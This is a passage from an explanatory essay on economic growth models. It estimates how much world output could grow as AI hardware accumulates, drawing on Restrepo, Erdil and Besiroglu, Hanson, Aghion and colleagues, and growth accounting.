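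Hardware growth already falls within the faster half of the table. Annual additions of AI chips, growing 2.5-fold a year, double about every nine months. Even on the slower path, where spending stays a constant share of the economy, they grow 34% a year and double every 2.4 years. World output would grow this fast only if it came to depend mainly on the amount of hardware.

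## What economic models say a hardware path implies for growth

The economic growth from a given number of brain-equivalents depends on what the machines can replace, how the economy pays for them and which jobs still need people. The same hardware could raise output by a third every year, or by a tenth just once.

The examples mostly use the slower of the earlier hardware paths, in which annual additions start at 10 million brain-equivalents in 2025 and grow 34% a year. Each machine lasts three years, so the total stock is 2.3 times the latest year's additions.

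### Machines that replace workers one for one

Suppose that one brain-equivalent does the work of one person. A standard formula for output is then

output = A × capital^0.4 × (workers + machines)^0.6

A is the level of technology, and 0.6 is roughly labour's share of world income. Capital here means everything else that firms use, such as buildings and vehicles. If capital stays fixed, 1% more labour raises output by 0.6%.

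About 3.6 billion people have jobs. A billion machine workers would multiply the labour supply by 4.6 / 3.6, or 1.28, and 1.28^0.6 is 1.16, so output would rise 16%. A trillion would multiply output by 29. If other capital grew in proportion to the labour supply, a billion would raise output 28% and a trillion would multiply it by 279.

These gains happen once. If the world installed another billion machines every year, output would grow 16% in the first year, 12.5% in the second and 10% in the third, because each billion would be a smaller share of the labour supply than the last. Growth lasts only if the additions keep growing. The table shows how much growth the 34% path would add to what the economy would have had anyway.

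| Year | Machines installed | Extra growth, other capital fixed | Extra growth, other capital in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 99 million | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 2040 | 1.8 billion | 5.5% | 9.4% |
| 2050 | 34 billion | 17% | 30% |
| 2060 | 630 billion | 19% | 34% |

The one-for-one assumption overstates the work machines would do in some ways and understates it in others. A machine that runs continuously works about 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time employee. At 40% of its rated speed, it does the work of 1.75 people, and a billion such machines would raise output by 27% instead of 16%. Software efficiency matters far more than hours. If programs were a thousand times less efficient than the brain, the same billion machines would raise output by less than 0.02%.

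The last column of the table is closely related to the model in *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025). He assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, including physical work through computer-controlled machines, and that compute keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work, such as producing energy, also expands or becomes more valuable without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, can stay at its present level without limiting growth.

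Restrepo proves that such an economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Output then becomes

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace the workers)

plus a limited amount from supplementary work that people keep. Compute and people add together instead of multiplying each other, so in the long run output grows exactly as fast as compute. People still earn wages, but never more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

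If AI also does the science, growth is multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate for the US economy that corresponds to a 1/β of 0.32. At that value, hardware growth of 34% a year would produce output growth of 47% a year. Output growth becomes infinite only if compute growth becomes infinite.

His result describes a limit that current hardware is far from reaching. At the central brain estimate, replacing 3.6 billion workers takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP/s, while the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 provide 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Even if programs could already do every job, doubling that stock would raise output only about 0.6%. On the 34% path, the machines match the human workforce in about 2042, and output then grows about half as fast as hardware.

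It also matters whether hardware or software is scarcer along the way. When hardware is scarce, Restrepo finds that automation spreads gradually as hardware accumulates. When software is scarce, extra hardware does nothing for a task until someone works out how to automate it, and then the change is sudden.

The strongest objection to his model is that it assumes compute will keep growing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. Without cheaper chips or better algorithms, more compute requires proportionally more money, and the economy could settle at a fixed amount of compute with much work still not worth automating. They cite a study of computer vision in which human labour stays cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halves every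 year. AI chips have improved by 30% to 49% a year, much faster than microprocessors did in 2008–2013, so the objection is stronger for the 2040s than for the next few years.

Thompson and colleagues add that materials such as rare earth minerals could limit output even if machines could do all the work. But they think Restrepo assumes more than he needs to. Machines don't have to replace athletes, for example, if the tasks they can do are enough for output to keep growing.

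Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly expect that once human thinking is no longer essential to production, output growth will rise towards the rate at which the economy accumulates compute and robots. They put that rate at 20% to 30% a year, based on Moore's Law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips. This estimate refers to general-purpose computing, and the compute used to train leading AI models has been growing much faster.

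Projections of steady 20% to 30% annual growth assume that energy and other equipment never run short, which is hard to defend up to a trillion brain-equivalents. They are also hard to reconcile with falling chip prices. If output grew 30% a year and firms kept spending the same share of it on hardware, a 30% yearly gain in price-performance would make hardware grow 69% a year (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). Output growth would then have to rise again to catch up. Growth can stay at 20% to 30% only if chips stop getting cheaper, firms spend a shrinking share of output on them, or something other than compute limits output.

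### Machines bought out of output

The first table leaves out this feedback. Machine workers raise output, and firms can spend part of the extra output on more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how fast an economy would grow this way if the price of hardware never changed and technology stood still. They use American data for 2019, when 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion a year, and set labour's share at 0.7. The result is

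growth = 1,262 × s × c^−0.7

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, and c is the cost in dollars of a machine that does one person's work. With s at 0.2 and c at $15,000, growth is 0.30, or 30% a year. It stays at that rate for as long as c stays the same.

The $15,000 figure assumes that doing a brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s and that chips run at 40% of their rated speed. It uses a generous rated speed for an H100 of about 4 × 10^15 operations a second, which is twice the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI lists and four times the 16-bit speed. The table applies the same formula to other costs.

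| Cost per machine worker | What the cost assumes | Growth at 20% saving |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | 30% |
| $42,500 | B300 chips at 40% of their 16-bit speed | 15% |
| $115,000 | Their estimate plus a $100,000 robot | 7% |
| $150,000 | Their estimate, but a brain needs 10^16 FLOP/s | 6% |

(These are instantaneous rates. A rate of 30% compounds to 35% over a full year.)

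The cost of robots makes a large difference. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of the $15,000, but mention that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. Mass production could lower that price a great deal, and many jobs need no robot. Still, cheap computing alone does not produce explosive growth if most work also needs an expensive robot.

Wear, which the formula ignores, matters even more. If chips last three years, the economy loses about a third of its machine workers every year and must replace them before it can add more. With that loss and a 5% yearly loss of other capital, growth in the first row falls from 30% to about 5%. Restoring 30% growth takes a saving rate of 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this in a footnote and point out that East Asian countries have saved around 40%. The world as a whole invests about a quarter of its output.

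Falling hardware prices, however, raise growth. If price-performance improves 30% a year, the growth rate rises by a fifth each year, from 10% to 12% to 14.4%, because 1.3^0.7 is 1.20. At that rate, chips that cost $42,500 per worker would cost about $15,000 after four years. Under this formula, growth keeps rising as long as hardware gets cheaper, but it never becomes infinite in finite time.

An older model settles at a steady rate even while prices fall. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output, which keeps growth from running away. His formula is

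growth = (t + h × n + m × p) / (1 − k − m)

Here t is the growth of general technology, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights h, m and k show how much output depends on human labour, computers and other capital.

Hanson's model of an economy where machines can't yet do human jobs gives human labour a weight of 0.25, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. Technology grows 1% a year, population grows 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. With these values, the economy grows 4.3% a year. Once machines can do every job, the weight on human labour shifts to computers, raising theirs to 0.27. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs and human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months.

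Nearly all of that acceleration comes from cheaper computers. If p is zero, growth with machine intelligence is 4.3%, the same as in the economy without it. If p matches a 30% yearly gain in price-performance, growth is 35% and the economy doubles about every two years. Hanson called his numbers conservative, but the growth rate is also sensitive to them. Raising the three weights by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months.

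The strongest objection to Hanson's result is that his model assumes machines appear as soon as someone pays for them and never wear out. Real growth at 45% would require chip factories, power stations and everything else to expand at about the same pace. He also noted that his study of earlier growth modes gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years, but the world economy is still growing about 3% a year.

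Epoch AI's simulator *GATE* (2025) covers this gap with adjustment costs, which make each new unit of capital more expensive the faster investment happens. It combines these with models of how compute improves AI and how AI takes over tasks, and with a growth model in which the amount of investment responds to conditions. Users can try different values and policies in an interactive version, which helps them find out which assumptions matter. But a simulated growth rate is only as reliable as the values entered, and little can be measured yet for the key ones, such as the compute needed to automate a given task.

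None of these cases requires better technology beyond computers, but research could speed up growth further. Erdil and Besiroglu give a simple condition for growth that keeps accelerating:

r + d > 1

Growth accelerates when d + r is greater than 1. Doubling every input that money can buy multiplies output by 2^d, so d is 1 when output exactly doubles. The return on research, r, is assumed to be 0.32. Before AI, the economy could not buy more labour by investing, which kept d too low for growth to accelerate. If machines can do the work, d could be close to 1 and the sum about 1.3. Shortages of land, energy or anything else would have to pull d below 0.68 to stop the acceleration.

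Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, AI systems too unreliable to deploy, and customers who prefer human service. They rate each one "unlikely" (a 10% to 33% chance on their scale) or less likely to block it. If the nine were independent, taking the midpoint of each one's range would give explosive growth only about a one in four chance. But they argue that the objections overlap, since powerful AI would help get around many obstacles at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. That conclusion depends heavily on how much the objections overlap, which nobody has measured.

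### Work that still needs people

Compute and labour may need each other, as a delivery van needs a driver. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Below 1, the scarce input holds output back. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a compute share of 10% of income, output relative to today is

output = 1 / (0.1 / C + 0.9 / L)

where C and L are the amounts of compute and labour relative to today. Doubling compute raises output 5%, and a tenfold increase raises it 10%. Unlimited compute makes the first term vanish and leaves 1 / 0.9, a gain of 11%. If compute started at this share and grew 34% a year, it would add 2.6% to output in the first year and less than 0.1% in the fifteenth.

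| Elasticity of substitution | Largest gain if compute earns 1% of income | If it earns 10% | If it earns 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 11% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 52% | 4.2-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu report that studies of capital and labour in the American economy find elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. All of these gains assume that compute only does more of the tasks it already does. The limits change when machines take over new tasks.

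*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models an economy made up of many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between them below 1. Labour does each task until it is automated, and then capital does it. As automated goods become cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on what machines cannot yet do. This is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who noticed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy.

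In their main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Almost everything is eventually automatic, yet growth stays steady and labour still earns about two-thirds of income, because the last human tasks are both essential and expensive. Their equations imply

growth = θ / (1 − elasticity)

where θ is the fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remainder a year gives growth of 2%, about what rich countries have seen per person since 1900. Growth of 30% would require about 13% a year, and enough saving for capital to keep up.

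Simpler models of automation predict that growth and capital's share of income both rise as machines spread, but in the twentieth-century United States both were fairly stable. Aghion and colleagues' model can explain this stability with steady automation. But their example assumes that people always have some essential task left, and it treats the pace of automation as given.

Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar formula to calculate the total gain and get very different numbers. If machines supply unlimited work on all but a fraction f of tasks, and workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^2 at an elasticity of 0.5. With 10% of tasks left, output rises 100-fold. Removing the limit on the other tasks gives a factor of ten, and concentrating all the workers on the remaining tenth gives another factor of ten. The 11% and the 100-fold gain use the same elasticity,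 but the 11% assumes that machines do more of what they already did, while the 100-fold gain assumes that they take over nine-tenths of all tasks.

Even a 10,000-fold rise is growth of only 12% a year if it takes 80 years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the last tasks matter most. If machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year, instead of a constant fraction of those remaining, then with unlimited machine work and an elasticity of 0.5, output grows 2% in the first year, 4% when half the tasks are automated and 23% when a tenth remain. Growth doesn't pass 30% until the 93rd year. So whether bottlenecks prevent explosive growth or only delay it depends on whether automation is ever completed.

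Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a long delay in automation. Erdil and Besiroglu count slow progress in robotics among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, though they still think it is unlikely to prevent it. If half of all tasks needed human hands, unlimited compute could raise output fourfold at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. An economy growing 30% a year would reach that limit in a little over five years. Growth would briefly pass the explosive threshold, then slow because there were too few workers for the physical tasks.

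Their approximation of unlimited machine work also depends on a condition that can be checked against hardware counts. They estimated that the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. If machines eventually supply only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, even full automation raises output no more than tenfold.

### Converting growth rates into hardware, and hardware into growth rates

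If hardware prices stay constant and spending on hardware stays a constant share of output, the number of brain-equivalents added each year grows at the same rate as the economy. An economy growing 30% a year then takes 26 years to go from adding a billion brain-equivalents a year to adding a trillion, while one that doubles every month takes ten months.

| Growth of the world economy | Billion to trillion a year, constant hardware prices | With price-performance improving 30% a year |
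|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 234 years | 24 years |
| 18% a year | 42 years | 16 years |
| 30% a year | 26 years | 13 years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 7 years |
| Doubling every month | 10 months | just under 10 months |

In the top row, an economy growing 3% a year can increase its hardware additions 34% a year because each dollar buys more hardware over time. Its additions reach a billion brain-equivalents a year in 2041 and a trillion in 2064, without any acceleration in output. The count alone therefore doesn't imply a singularity. An ordinary economy could add a trillion brain-equivalents a year, as long as the electricity is affordable and the machines do work that adds little to output.

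A growth explosion could happen even if relatively few brain-equivalents were added each year. If the economy grew 30% a year for five years and hardware prices stayed constant, the yearly addition would rise from 13 million brain-equivalents to only 48 million. Five years at the recent pace of 2.5-fold a year would raise it to nearly 1.3 billion, in an economy that might still be growing 3% a year. The economy adding less hardware would be the one with the growth explosion if software were efficient enough for 48 million brain-equivalents to do the work of billions of people.

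The growth in the bottom row would also require factories that can double every month. The fastest growth that Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China's, at about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% at its peak. They consider it possible for an economy to sustain twice that peak, or 30% a year, with AI helping to build the new capacity.

### Why compute grows so much faster than output

Computing capacity has grown faster than the economy for decades. By Hilbert and López's count, the world's computing capacity rose about 270,000-fold from 1986 to 2007, while an economy growing 3% a year would not quite double in those 21 years. In the 2020s, the AI computing capacity added each year has grown 2.5-fold annually, while the economy has still grown about 3% a year.

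Growth accounting explains how both can be true. Economists estimate an input's contribution to growth by multiplying two numbers:

contribution to growth = share of income × growth of the input

Labour receives roughly 60% of income, so expanding it by 1% adds about 0.6 percentage points to growth. An input whose share of income is close to zero can expand enormously without adding much to growth.

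No direct figure is available for the income earned by compute, but spending on AI chips, which was 0.17% of gross world product in 2025, can stand in for it. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is a continuous rate of 92%. Multiplying that by 0.17% gives a contribution of about 0.16 percentage points, which would be about a twentieth of world growth. Using the roughly $1 trillion of total AI investment expected in 2026 would raise the contribution to about 0.8 points, but that is too high because that total includes buildings and power supplies, which grow more slowly than chip performance.

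By the same formula, raising world growth from 3% to 30% at the present pace of hardware growth would require compute to earn about 25% of all income. On the 34% path, it would require about 80%. Both figures are more than a hundred times the share of income now spent on chips. Growth accounting leaves out compute's effect on research, which can raise productivity even if the compute itself earns little. Cunningham and colleagues separate skill at AI research from skill at other work, so even very fast AI progress need not raise output quickly.

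The share of income that goes to machines changes as compute grows. In the equations of Aghion and colleagues, automating more tasks raises that share, while cheaper machines lower it when the elasticity is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the machines per worker without automating any new tasks halves machines' income relative to labour's. In Restrepo's model, the effect of automation outweighs the effect of cheaper machines, and compute eventually receives all the income.

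The share of output spent on AI chips has risen from under 0.04% in 2023 to 0.17% in 2025, even as their price for a given performance fell. Buyers may be finding new uses for the chips, but this could also be an investment boom that is running ahead of income. The two will be hard to tell apart until the chips have had a few years to earn back their cost.
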